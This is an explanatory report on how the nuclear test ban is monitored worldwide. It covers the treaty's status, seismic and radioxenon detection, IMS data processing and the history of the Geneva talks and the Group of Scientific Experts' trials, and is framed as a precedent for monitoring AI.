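# Global Monitoring of Nuclear Tests, and Whether a Similar Sensor Network Could Watch AI Activity

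## What the test ban forbids and what a nuclear explosion sends out

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, military or civilian. The treaty has not entered into force, but an organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs its worldwide network of monitoring stations, the International Monitoring System (IMS). The stations record shaking in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and traces of radioactivity. The IMS is an obvious precedent for having states monitor artificial intelligence, for instance the computing runs that produce the largest models. Whether the precedent carries over depends partly on politics and partly on physics. A nuclear explosion sends out signals in every direction, and the people who set it off can weaken them but have trouble stopping them altogether.

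### The ban and its legal status

States have set off more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, according to the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, in The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but still allowed them underground. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited the yield, or energy released, of American and Soviet tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tonnes of the explosive TNT. The CTBT bans the tests that these two treaties still allowed. The UN General Assembly approved it by 158 votes to 3 on 10 September 1996, according to the US Geological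 Survey (USGS), and it opened for signature two weeks later.

The core of the treaty is one short article, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998). In it, each state promises "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", to prevent such explosions anywhere under its control, and not to cause, encourage or take part in one elsewhere.

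The Federation of American Scientists' analysis *Article I* explains the treaty's brief wording. The negotiators did not list the environments in which explosions are banned, because a list might have left a loophole. They added "any other nuclear explosion" to rule out so-called peaceful explosions, since any nuclear explosion can yield military knowledge. China wanted to keep peaceful explosions legal for much of the negotiation. It eventually gave way in return for a clause that lets a later review conference reconsider the matter, but only by consensus.

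The treaty also does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States thought a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably cause trouble. The treaty forbids nuclear explosions but not the capability to produce them, so most of what a weapons laboratory does stays legal: computer modelling, laser fusion on millimetre-sized pellets, and "subcritical" experiments, in which chemical explosives squeeze nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. (Under the usual "zero-yield" reading, the treaty bans any explosion that involves such a reaction, however small.) Even preparing a test is legal, because the negotiators rejected a ban on preparations as unnecessary, too hard to define and too costly to verify. Banning only the explosion made monitoring much easier, because an explosion has physical effects far away and the capability to produce one mostly doesn't.

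The treaty takes effect 180 days after ratification by all 44 states listed in its second annex, which had nuclear power or research reactors when the treaty was negotiated (CTBTO, *Text of the Treaty*). As of 17 February, 187 states had signed and 178 had ratified, but nine of the required 44 ratifications were still missing (CTBTO, 2026). Tonga's accession on 7 July raised the totals to 188 and 179 (CTBTO, 2026), but Tonga is not one of the 44. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have neither signed nor ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. The US Senate had rejected the treaty by 51 to 48 in 1999.

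The treaty provides for on-site inspections, in which an international team searches the suspected area, but no state can request one until the treaty is in force. For now, monitoring relies on distant sensors.

### What leaves the site of an explosion

The signs of a nuclear explosion that a distant sensor can detect depend on where the device goes off. *CTBT Monitoring Technical Challenges that Drive Research*, from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, lists sound waves, stress waves, flashes of light, radioactive gases and clouds of debris.

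An explosion in the air produces a flash and a blast wave. The blast wave weakens as it spreads and becomes sound. Much of this sound is infrasound, which is too low for people to hear and can travel thousands of kilometres. Radioactive debris drifts with the wind. An explosion under water sends out a pressure pulse, and the ocean carries sound so well that a few well-placed microphones can cover an entire basin.

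The heat of an underground explosion vaporises and melts the surrounding rock, opening a cavity. A shock wave travels outward from the cavity, crushing and cracking the rock. Further out, the wave is too weak to do permanent damage, and the rock flexes and springs back. From there on it is a seismic wave, of the same general kind that an earthquake makes. Every known test since 1980 has taken place underground, where the National Academies rank seismology as the most effective detection method, so detecting tests depends mainly on seismic stations.

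The signals pass from one medium to another. In *A new era of nuclear test verification* (2014), Auer and Prior, who both had experience of the Vienna system, point out that shaking ground pushes on the air above it and makes infrasound, an underwater explosion shakes the seabed, and a large blast in the air can shake the ground beneath.

Seismic waves come in three main kinds:

- Compressional waves, or P waves, squeeze and stretch the rock along the direction in which they travel. They are the fastest (about 6 kilometres a second in the crust, faster below it), so they reach a station first.
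- Shear waves, or S waves, move the rock sideways, across the direction of travel. They go at a bit over half the speed of P waves and cannot pass through liquid.
- Surface waves travel along the Earth's outer layers and arrive last. They roll or sway the ground with a slower rhythm.

An explosion and an earthquake make these waves in different proportions because the rock at the source moves differently. An explosion pushes outward on all sides at once, so a seismometer in any direction should first record movement away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault, so the first movement is away from the source at stations ahead of a moving block and toward the source at stations behind it. Sliding is also a shearing motion, which makes strong S waves, whereas a perfectly even push would make none at the source.

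Real explosions are less tidy than this. The shock can release strain already in the rock, in effect setting off a small earthquake along with the explosion. At some past tests, this inverted the surface waves at certain stations. The push may also be uneven. Howe, Ekström and Richards (2020), in *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses*, re-examined Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and inferred that shallow explosions typically push harder vertically than sideways, with the two becoming more equal at greater depth. For a small event, background noise may hide the first movement. The contrast between a push and a slip is the right place to start, but analysts need several measurements to use it.

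### From magnitude to yield

Magnitude measures the size of a seismic event on a logarithmic scale, where each additional unit means ten times the ground movement. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) describes the original scale, used in southern California. Its inventor charted how the peak movement on a seismogram shrinks with distance, and used that curve to convert any reading into what an instrument 100 kilometres from the event would have recorded. The usual measure for nuclear tests is body-wave magnitude (mb), which is calculated from P waves that have travelled through the Earth's interior.

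To get from magnitude to yield, seismologists need explosions for which they know both. Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk supplied the best-known relation for hard rock, which Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give as

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where Y is the yield in kilotons. One kiloton gives mb 4.45, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. Ten kilotons gives 5.2.

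Monitors do this calculation in reverse, estimating yield from magnitude. Auer and Prior report a magnitude of mb 4.1 for North Korea's first test in 2006. Subtracting 4.45 gives −0.35, and dividing by 0.75 gives about −0.47. Raising 10 to that power gives a yield of about 0.34 kilotons, or 340 tonnes of TNT.

An error of 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by about 36%, and a difference of one full unit corresponds to a factor of more than 20 in yield.

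A larger uncertainty comes from the rock. For explosions below the water table at the Nevada Test Site, the relation is mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y. With that equation, the same magnitude of 4.1 gives a yield of about 1.7 kilotons, five times the earlier estimate. Nevada is tectonically active, and the warmer rock beneath it absorbs more of the P waves, so a given explosion looks about half a magnitude smaller than it would at Semipalatinsk. Khalturin and colleagues think the Semipalatinsk relation holds for old, stable regions, which include much of North America and Eurasia. But anyone estimating the yield of a test at a new site has to decide which known site it resembles, and that choice can affect the estimate more than the quality of the measurement does.

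This caused trouble in the early test-ban talks. In 1960 the Soviet Union fired 660 tonnes of chemical explosive underground in Kyrgyzstan and told the Geneva negotiators that the shot was seismically equal to 5 kilotons under the conditions of Rainier, the first contained American underground test, in Nevada. Albert Latter, an American physicist who had helped to develop the theory of muffled explosions, refused to accept this without supporting details. The claim now looks reasonable, since by the two relations above, 660 tonnes at Semipalatinsk matches roughly 3 kilotons in Nevada, more than half the Soviet figure.

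Researchers are still refitting these constants. Peacock (2026), in *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, derived a new relation from the Soviet programme of civilian explosions, leaving out shots in cavities and near the surface because they transmit their energy differently. The classic way to cheat on the ban is to set off the device in a large underground cavity, where the walls take up the pressure gently and much less energy becomes seismic waves. This is called decoupling. Khalturin and colleagues cite a prediction that a fully decoupled explosion of about 5 kilotons would register between magnitude 3 and 3.5, while the hard-rock relation gives about magnitude 5 for the same yield.

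### Radioactive xenon

Seismic waves can reveal an explosion, but a large chemical charge fired all at once in hard rock makes much the same waves as a nuclear device of equal yield. Radioactivity distinguishes the nuclear explosion from the chemical one.

When uranium or plutonium atoms split, they leave behind a mixture of lighter radioactive elements. Most of these condense quickly. In an underground test, they stick to nearby surfaces or end up in molten rock, which traps them as it cools. Xenon, one of these elements, is a noble gas, so it hardly reacts with anything and stays a gas at ordinary temperatures. It can seep up through cracks to the surface and travel on the wind as single atoms, without dust to carry it. Containment, the trapping of radioactive products in the surrounding rock, therefore tends to fail first for xenon, though a well-contained test may trap the xenon too.

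Four forms of radioactive xenon, together called radioxenon, matter for monitoring. The number in each name is the atomic mass, and the "m" marks a nucleus that holds extra energy for a while before releasing it. The half-lives below come from Auer and Prior. The other columns are calculated from them, assuming simple decay and ignoring any new xenon that forms later from other fission products.

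| Form | Half-life | Left after 1 week | Left after 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xe-131m | 11.8 days | 66% | 19% |
| Xe-133 | 5.25 days | 40% | 2.5% |
| Xe-133m | 2.2 days | 11% | about 0.01% |
| Xe-135 | 9.17 hours | 0.0003% | practically none |

These half-lives are long enough for some of the gas to reach a distant station, and short enough that last year's xenon does not build up in the air. Because the half-lives differ, the proportions of the isotopes in a sample change with time and roughly indicate how long ago the gas was produced. Krypton-85, another noble gas from fission, is much less useful because the atmosphere already holds so much of it.

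Nuclear power stations and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon all the time, so detecting it isn't enough to show that there was an explosion. An explosion produces more Xe-133m and Xe-135 relative to Xe-133 than a reactor does, so analysts can often tell the two sources apart when a sample contains two or more of these isotopes. When it contains only Xe-133, they usually can't, and have to use weather data to work out where the air came from.

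### Detection and identification

Detection means recording that an event happened. Identification means establishing what kind of event it was, and it needs a stronger signal because the evidence lies in finer features, such as the direction of the first movement, the balance between P, S and surface waves, and the ratio of two xenon isotopes. A faint event may show up at a few stations only as a P wave, which can be enough to locate it but gives almost no evidence of its cause. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) also treats location, characterisation and attribution (working out who did it) as separate capabilities.

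Industrial blasting makes monitoring harder, though less than people once feared. Khalturin and colleagues estimate that the world uses about 5 million tonnes of chemical explosives a year, including a few hundred blasts of more than a kiloton. If all of these explosives shook the ground as efficiently as a contained nuclear test, seismologists would face thousands of events a year between magnitude 3.5 and 4.5. The true number is about a hundred times smaller because mines fire their charges in a staggered sequence to break rock, which typically reduces the magnitude by 1.5 to 2 units. A few sites do set off large blasts that transfer their energy to the ground efficiently, and those may need special attention.

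The CTBTO said in its February statement that the IMS can identify events consistent with a nuclear test down to approximately 500 tonnes of TNT, or about mb 4.2 on the Semipalatinsk relation. North Korea's first test falls slightly below that level, so the figure is better treated as a rough threshold than a strict cutoff. The network also detects much smaller events. On 22 June 2020 it recorded two very small ones in western China, 12 seconds apart. The CTBTO says its data alone cannot establish with confidence what caused them.

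## The International Monitoring System: stations, data and who decides

The treaty lists the location of every IMS facility, with 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 host countries. More than half of the stations are seismic. Primary seismic stations send data to Vienna continuously, while auxiliary ones are designed to send data when requested by the International Data Centre (IDC), the CTBTO office that processes the data. In the table, the planned numbers come from CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map* and the certified numbers from CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Certification means that the CTBTO has checked a facility against its technical specifications. The last column shows the average data availability of the certified stations, roughly the share of the expected data that they delivered, and comes from CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat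 of the Preparatory Commission* (2025).

| Facility | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 | Data availability, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 88% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 84% |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 98% |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | 85% |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | 96% (particles), 87% (xenon) |
| Laboratories | 16 | 14 | – |
| Total | 337 | 307 | – |

Floyd (2026) gave the same total, 307 of 337, in February. News reports sometimes describe all 307 as stations, but 14 are laboratories. On 5 October 2026 the CTBTO certified one more facility, an American infrasound station at Palmer Station in Antarctica. That makes 308, if no other facility has gained or lost its certificate since February. According to University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*, the site is hard to resupply with fuel, so its builders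 chose solar panels and batteries and had to run it on half the power that other IMS sites use.

The most serious gap is in xenon monitoring. Forty of the 80 radionuclide stations are supposed to measure radioactive xenon as well as airborne particles. At the end of 2025, 32 had the equipment, and only 26 of those systems were certified. The shortfall weakens the network's ability to tell a nuclear explosion from a chemical one. Five primary seismic stations were also missing, and work on three of them had not started.

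A certificate doesn't guarantee that a station is working. At the end of 2025, all 11 hydroacoustic stations were certified, yet half of the station off Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, had sent no data since a seabed cable broke in March 2014. A cable ship repaired it in June 2026, according to CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*, and hydroacoustics became the first of the four technologies with every station fully operational. Under the specifications, primary seismic stations should deliver 98% of their data. The 45 certified stations have delivered 88%, so the network has had the equivalent of about 40 of its 50 primary stations at any one time.

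### Who pays

Much of the equipment is now old, and the CTBTO's main expense is shifting from building stations to keeping them running. In 2025 it completed or advanced 62 projects to replace or overhaul worn-out equipment. Its budget for 2026 is $139.3 million, the same as for 2025. Part of that is in euros, converted at one dollar each, and at the July 2025 exchange rate the total would be nearer $149 million. Since 1997 the organisation has had about $3.1 billion to spend, and some 80% of it went to verification.

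The signatories pay yearly contributions on a scale adapted from the United Nations scale. The CTBTO had collected about 84% of the 2025 contributions by the end of that year, down from roughly 94% a year earlier. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists 94 states that had paid for 2026 in full by 26 July. The United States was not among them, and China had paid only part.

This budget largely excludes auxiliary seismic stations, because the treaty requires each host country to pay to run and maintain its own. Some developing countries struggle to do so, and the European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have been helping.

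The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, objects that the US Department of Defense spends millions of dollars a year on America's own IMS stations while the US contribution to the CTBTO in Vienna helps run other countries' stations. It calls this double billing. The objection has some merit for the primary, infrasound and radionuclide stations, but less for the auxiliary ones, which every host country is supposed to pay for.

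### One signal, from the ground to the bulletin

*CTBTO: Goals, Networks, Data Analysis and Data Availability* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012) describes how the IDC turns ground motion into a list of events. Nearly all the contributors worked at the IDC. Some settings may have changed since 2012, but one contributor, Ivan Kitov, still describes the same basic sequence in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026).

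Suppose a small explosion goes off underground, 2,000 kilometres from a primary station. The P wave takes about four minutes to get there. The station's seismometer also picks up the constant trembling of the ground from wind, surf and traffic, and the P wave may be no bigger than this noise. The station samples the motion at least 40 times a second, adds precise times and sends the data to Vienna, where 97% of it should arrive within five minutes.

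Computers at the IDC process the record in ten-minute blocks. They repair or mask gaps and spikes, then filter the record into several frequency bands, because noise can hide a signal in one band but not in another.

At 30 of the 50 primary stations they can do better, because these stations are arrays: groups of seismometers spread over a few kilometres, or over as many as 60. A passing wave reaches each sensor at a slightly different moment. The software assumes a direction and speed for the wave, shifts the records to cancel the delays that such a wave would cause, and adds them together. If the assumption is right, the signal from *n* sensors adds up to *n* times its original size. The noise differs from sensor to sensor and partly cancels, so it grows only by about √*n*. The signal therefore gains on the noise by a factor of

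*n* / √*n* = √*n*

Sixteen sensors give a factor of 4, though Kitov notes that the real gain is smaller, partly because the summed signals lose some strength. A factor of 4 in amplitude is 0.6 of a magnitude unit. By the Semipalatinsk relation, an explosion 0.6 units smaller has about a sixth of the yield, so an array can help the network detect much smaller explosions in the region around it.

Next comes the trigger. The software keeps two running averages of the size of the motion, a short-term average (STA) over about one second and a long-term average (LTA) over about 60 seconds. It declares a detection when

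STA / LTA > threshold

with a threshold that usually lies between about 3.5 and 6, depending on the station and the frequency band. The ratio measures the last second against the recent past at the same spot, so one rule can serve both a quiet desert and a windy island. Coyne and colleagues show an example from GERES, an array in Germany, with three differently steered and filtered sums of the same data. Their ratios peaked at 4.4, 7.5 and 3.0. The first two passed their thresholds, and the software kept the one with 7.5 for further work.

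This trigger responds to any sudden rise in energy, whatever the shape of the wave. That makes it robust, but it misses weak signals that analysts can sometimes recover by cross-correlation, which compares the record with those of earlier events from the same place.

An array also gives the wave's direction and its apparent speed along the surface. A P wave from a distant event comes up steeply, so it crosses the array at 11 kilometres a second or more. P waves from nearer events cross at roughly 6 to 11, and S waves at 3 to 6. The IDC treats anything slower as noise. A station with a single seismometer can also estimate direction from the way the ground moves, but much less accurately.

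A detection at one station could have many causes, so the IDC's software searches for places and times of origin that would explain detections at several stations. It scores each candidate event. For a P wave at an array, the arrival time adds 1.0 to the score and the direction and speed add 0.4 each, for a total of 1.8. Two arrays together give 3.6, just over the 3.55 that an event needs to enter the automatic lists. The final bulletin requires 4.6, which in effect means three primary stations. Auxiliary stations add nothing to the score. An explosion that only two primary stations record can therefore appear in an automatic list but not in the final bulletin.

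To locate the event, the software starts from a rough guess and predicts when the wave should have reached each station. It then adjusts the latitude, longitude, depth and time of origin to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ [(observed arrival time − predicted arrival time) / σ]²

Here σ is the expected error for that station, which combines the error in reading the arrival with the error in the model of how fast waves travel through the Earth. The sum can also include directions and speeds. The software repeats the adjustment until it moves the event by less than half a kilometre and half a second.

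The estimated location comes with an error ellipse, an area on the map that should contain the true location nine times out of ten if the assumed errors are right. More stations, and stations on more sides of the event, make the ellipse smaller. At a conference covered by the Seismological Society of America in *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years of Nuclear Monitoring* (2025), the CTBTO's Xyoli Pérez Campos said the uncertain area for North Korea's tests had shrunk over the years from about 800 to about 100 square kilometres.

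The first automatic list comes out an hour after the event. Meanwhile, the IDC requests data from auxiliary stations within 30 degrees (about 3,300 kilometres) of the estimated location and from others that probably recorded the event. It uses these data, along with any that arrived late, to produce a second list three hours after the event and a third list after six hours.

Human analysts then correct the third automatic list, removing false events and adding missed ones, to produce the Reviewed Event Bulletin. The IDC aims to publish it within ten days, or within 48 hours if the treaty enters into force. Kitov estimates that only about 60% of the events in the bulletin start from the third automatic list. The rest come from other procedures, including searches from scratch. In 2025 a technical working group of the member states approved a program called NET-VISA as the analysts' new starting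 point. It uses Bayesian statistics to weigh the detections against prior expectations, such as how often events occur in a given area.

Radionuclide data take longer to arrive. Xenon first has to drift to a station, which may then spend up to a day collecting air and another day measuring it. The whole network carries an average of only 36 gigabytes of data and results a day.

### What the 500-tonne figure means

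The CTBTO has changed how it describes the network's reach. In an October 2025 statement, its Executive Secretary, Robert Floyd, said that the IMS "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (Floyd, 2025). In a statement on 6 February 2026, he made a narrower claim, that it could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima yield (Floyd, 2026). Eleven days later, he used the same figure for *identifying* events consistent with a nuclear test. In April, Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, quoted him as being "way less confident" below 500 tonnes.

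The version about identification fits the evidence best, because the IMS detects much smaller events. Five hundred tonnes is also better than the one kiloton that negotiators used as their working example when they compared designs for the network. But the ban has no lower limit, so some forbidden explosions would be too small for the network to identify or even record.

The smallest explosion the network can detect, measured in tonnes, varies from place to place. A 500-tonne explosion produces a magnitude of 4.2 in Semipalatinsk rock but only 3.7 in Nevada. Detection also depends on the distance and quality of the nearest stations. The finished network should have at least three primary stations within 20 degrees (about 2,200 kilometres) of any point on the continents, but some places will have sensitive arrays nearby and others single seismometers at noisy sites. Sensitivity also changes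 from day to day, because a station may be out of service or the aftershocks of a big earthquake can hide a small signal for a while.

Kitov counted more than 5,000 events between 2003 and 2025 in the IDC's bulletin for a block of Central Asia that includes much of western China. Small earthquakes outnumber large ones in a regular proportion, so a shortage of small events in a catalogue shows where it starts to miss them. In this region the shortage begins at about magnitude 4.0. Under the Semipalatinsk relation, that corresponds to an explosion of about 250 tonnes in hard rock, so the CTBTO's figure of 500 tonnes looks reasonable there, with a small margin.

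That calculation assumes nobody muffles the explosion in a cavity. Kitov says the IDC's threshold is too high to catch weapon-sized explosions hidden this way. He adds that gas from such a test could still seep out through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test. Thick salt would hold the gas in better.

### Signed data, open to every signatory

Most of the stations that would matter in a dispute are on the territory of states with an interest in the outcome, so the network needs a way to show that a host has not altered the data. Each station signs its data digitally with a secret key kept in a tamper-resistant device. Anyone who receives the data can check the signature against the station's public key. The check fails if someone has changed even one number along the way.

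A valid signature can't prove that the sensor was undisturbed, so seismic stations also report whether the vault door or borehole lid is open. A signature also can't stop a host from switching a station off. However, the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *Putting the CTBT into practice* points out that the coverage of many stations overlaps, which makes it harder to hide an event by interfering with one of them. Because seismic waves cross borders, a state that wanted to suppress the record of a large test would have to interfere with stations in other countries too.

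Every state that has signed the treaty can get the raw data and the IDC's results in near real time, whether or not it has ratified. The United States, Russia and China can therefore check one another's claims against the same records. States receive the data through a national data centre, usually a seismological or nuclear institute that the government picks. The public gets much less. The Reviewed Event Bulletin goes into the free catalogue of the International Seismological Centre. Researchers can apply for specific data under contract, but at the end of 2025 only 60 people in 13 countries had such access. Twenty-two states have agreements to use the data for tsunami warnings.

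### Who decides what an event was

The IDC lists and measures events and helps states analyse them, but it has no power to rule that an event was a nuclear test. The treaty leaves that judgement to the member states. They may also use their own satellites and seismic stations ("national technical means"), and may reach different conclusions from the same data.

In practice, analysis and judgement are less separate than this suggests. The IDC screens out events that look natural, based on their depth, whether they lie offshore, and the relative strength of their body waves and surface waves. CTBTO officials also comment in public. After two small events in northern Iran in October 2024, Pérez Campos said that research on telling explosions from earthquakes had been key to confirming that the events were natural. Few governments are likely to repeat that work before accepting the conclusion,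 but such statements are expert opinion and no state has to accept them.

There are good reasons for the arrangement. The large powers have their own monitoring systems and would have been unlikely to let an international office overrule them. The CTBTO depends on access to stations in Russia, China and the United States, and that access would be harder to keep if its staff had to declare that one of those countries had conducted a nuclear test. The drawback is that a dispute over a small event can go on indefinitely. Under the treaty, states can ask one another for clarification and request an on-site inspection, but only once it is in force.

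A state without seismologists can also make little use of its right to judge. Since 2022, 17 states have set up or revived a national data centre under a CTBTO programme, and 19 have received equipment. A government with no working centre has to rely on the IDC's bulletin or on what a better-equipped ally chooses to share.

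## How states built the network before they had a treaty in force

Governments agreed on the outline of a worldwide monitoring network in 1958, but did not then build it. From 1 July to 21 August 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to work out how to police a test ban. Four of the countries were Western and four belonged to the Soviet bloc, but Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later released, describes the meeting as in effect between the West and the Soviet Union.

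The scientists had little evidence to work with, because there had been only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, the American Rainier test of 1957 (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). The two sides also disagreed about the purpose of the meeting. President Eisenhower had called such studies "necessary preliminaries" to political decisions. The Soviet government took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while the American government took it to mean that the experts would find out whether one was feasible.

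### The control posts of 1958

The experts soon agreed on how to detect tests in the air and under water. Underground tests were harder, because the only accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was the direction of the first ground movement, which is often lost in noise. The size of the network depended on how small an explosion it had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 "control posts", spaced to pick up the sound of explosions in the air, and thought that existing earthquake stations could cover underground tests. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations.

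William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, plus ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90% of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. The conference recommended a version of it.

The Western experts wanted international staff at the posts because they did not want to rely on stations run by the country under suspicion. A technician could swap a few wires and reverse the recorded direction of the first movement, making an explosion look like an earthquake. In February 1959 the Soviet delegate rejected international staff even for posts in countries without nuclear weapons, such as India, Sweden and Mexico, according to *Deadlock at Geneva*, a news report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive.

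### How many inspections?

Penney's network would have left one in ten of the 5-kiloton events unexplained. The Soviet side estimated that this would mean 20 unexplained events a year, while the American side estimated 100. Each inspection team would have had to search 100 to 200 square kilometres, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* The West wanted to inspect every unexplained event, but the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide case by case, with each member holding a veto.

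Then the American estimates got much worse. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, drew on new Nevada tests and told Congress in 1959 that the Soviet Union and China alone would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could tell from a 5-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero. Romney had assumed 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, whereas Richards and Zavales give about 7,500. He had also underestimated the network's capability and the magnitude of explosions. His formula gave a magnitude of about 4.4 for a 5-kiloton explosion, but the same explosion in Semipalatinsk rock has a magnitude of about 5.0, and earthquakes of that size are roughly a quarter as common as those of 4.4.

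In the same year, Albert Latter presented the theory of decoupling, which held that setting off a bomb in a large cavity might weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Soviet delegates asked why a country that was serious about a treaty would spend time and money on ways to evade it.

The talks turned into haggling over how many inspections and monitoring stations to allow. In 1961 the United States asked for 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three. By early 1963 the United States was asking for 8 to 10 and the Soviet Union was offering 2 to 3. The two sides also discussed sealed automatic stations, or "black boxes". The United States thought seven might be enough, and the Soviet Union would accept three. They never agreed, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground testing legal and had no monitoring provisions.

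Inspection rules could also fail for technical reasons. In 1960 the Soviet Union proposed allowing inspections only where seismic stations could locate an event to within an area of 200 square kilometres and at a depth of no more than 60 kilometres. In December 1961 the United States fired the Gnome test 350 metres down in New Mexico salt. The seismic data put it at a depth of about 130 kilometres, and the real site lay outside the 200-square-kilometre area around the estimated location, so the Soviet rule would not have allowed inspectors to visit it.

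Richards and Zavales think that the low opinion of seismology did much to prevent a full ban. That seems right, but better seismology might not have been enough. The Soviet government saw inspections as a cover for spying, and President Kennedy probably lacked the Senate votes for a full ban even if the two sides had agreed on how many inspections to allow.

### Money for seismology

The dispute led to a large increase in funding for seismology. In March 1959 an American panel under Lloyd Berkner recommended spending about $18 million a year on the field, which had been getting about $0.7 million a year in national funding. The US government provided the money, and part of it paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standardised stations, most of them outside the United States. Their records of earthquakes helped to establish the theory of plate tectonics.

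Seismologists also found a much better way to identify explosions. An earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as large as those of an explosion with the same body-wave magnitude. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. Most of the progress came from watching real weapons tests after negotiators had given up on a full ban.

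### The Group of Scientific Experts

Scientists continued to meet occasionally at the Geneva disarmament conference. Console (2025) recalls in *The GSE Story* that after one such meeting in July 1973, two young Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. They wanted a standing group with a mandate from governments. On 22 July 1976, the conference created the Group of Scientific Experts and tasked it with specifying an international seismic network, the links for exchanging data and the centres to process them. Its members came from both sides of the Cold War.

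The group did not negotiate a ban, so it could keep working while governments had no interest in one. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2019) credits it with helping to keep the idea of a full ban alive. Political disputes still arose at times. At the March 1986 session, some delegations wanted the group's future work to reflect the state of the test-ban talks, and others replied that this was outside its technical remit (Conference on Disarmament, 1986).

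The group ran three worldwide trials, GSETT-1, GSETT-2 and GSETT-3. The figures below come from its reports to the Conference on Disarmament: *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986) for the first trial, the 1991 report for the second, and *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996) for the third. The closing date of GSETT-3 is from Console.

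| | GSETT-1 | GSETT-2 | GSETT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | October–December 1984 | April–June 1991 | January 1995–February 2000 |
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 60 |
| Stations | 75 | 60 | 43 primary, 90 auxiliary (by August 1996) |
| Data exchanged | Readings, such as arrival times and amplitudes | Readings and pieces of the recorded waveforms | Waveforms, sent continuously or on request |
| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | Arlington, Virginia |

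In 1984 the main problem was communications. The stations sent their readings over the telex-like system that weather services used. An average day's traffic would have taken about two hours on a line carrying roughly ten characters a second, but about a quarter of the data never reached any centre. The centres received 89% of the data from stations in the northern hemisphere but only 44% from the southern, where stations were scarce and each one mattered more. A fourth centre, planned for Lima, never became fully operational, partly because the lines to Peru could not carry the traffic. About 30% of the messages that did arrive were duplicates, and one arrived 24 times.

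Analysts at most stations still took their readings from paper records. Local events overwhelmed some stations. For example, the station at Scott Base in Antarctica recorded 1,044 eruptions of Mount Erebus during the trial.

By 1991 the links between the centres were fast, but the analysis was the weak point. Only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins had been reported by all four centres. More than half of the wave arrivals that countries reported did not match any event. The bulletins generally came out a day or two after the seven-day target, and a few were more than two weeks late. About half of the stations were in or near Europe, so the network picked up many small quarry blasts there and far less elsewhere. The group had not yet studied how to identify the source of an event, although it called the subject crucial in its report.

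For GSETT-3 the group replaced the competing centres with a single one. This worked, and the centre's bulletins eventually listed 99,212 events. The stations were still in the wrong places, with many of the auxiliary ones in North America, Europe and Australia because those regions had stations to offer. In August 1996 only 38 of the 120 auxiliary stations planned for the IMS were taking part. The group also asked for cheaper communications, better data security and better estimates of depth and magnitude. But because the trial was running during the treaty negotiations, the diplomats could base the seismic part of the IMS on a working system.

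### Measuring each other's explosions

Between the first two trials, the United States and the Soviet Union tried a more intrusive approach. Neither had ratified the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited tests to 150 kilotons, and they still disagreed about how to verify it, because explosions of the same yield produced different seismic magnitudes at their test sites. A 150-kiloton test has a magnitude of about 6.1 under the relation between magnitude and yield for the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk. An analyst who used the relation for the Nevada site would estimate its yield at about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit.

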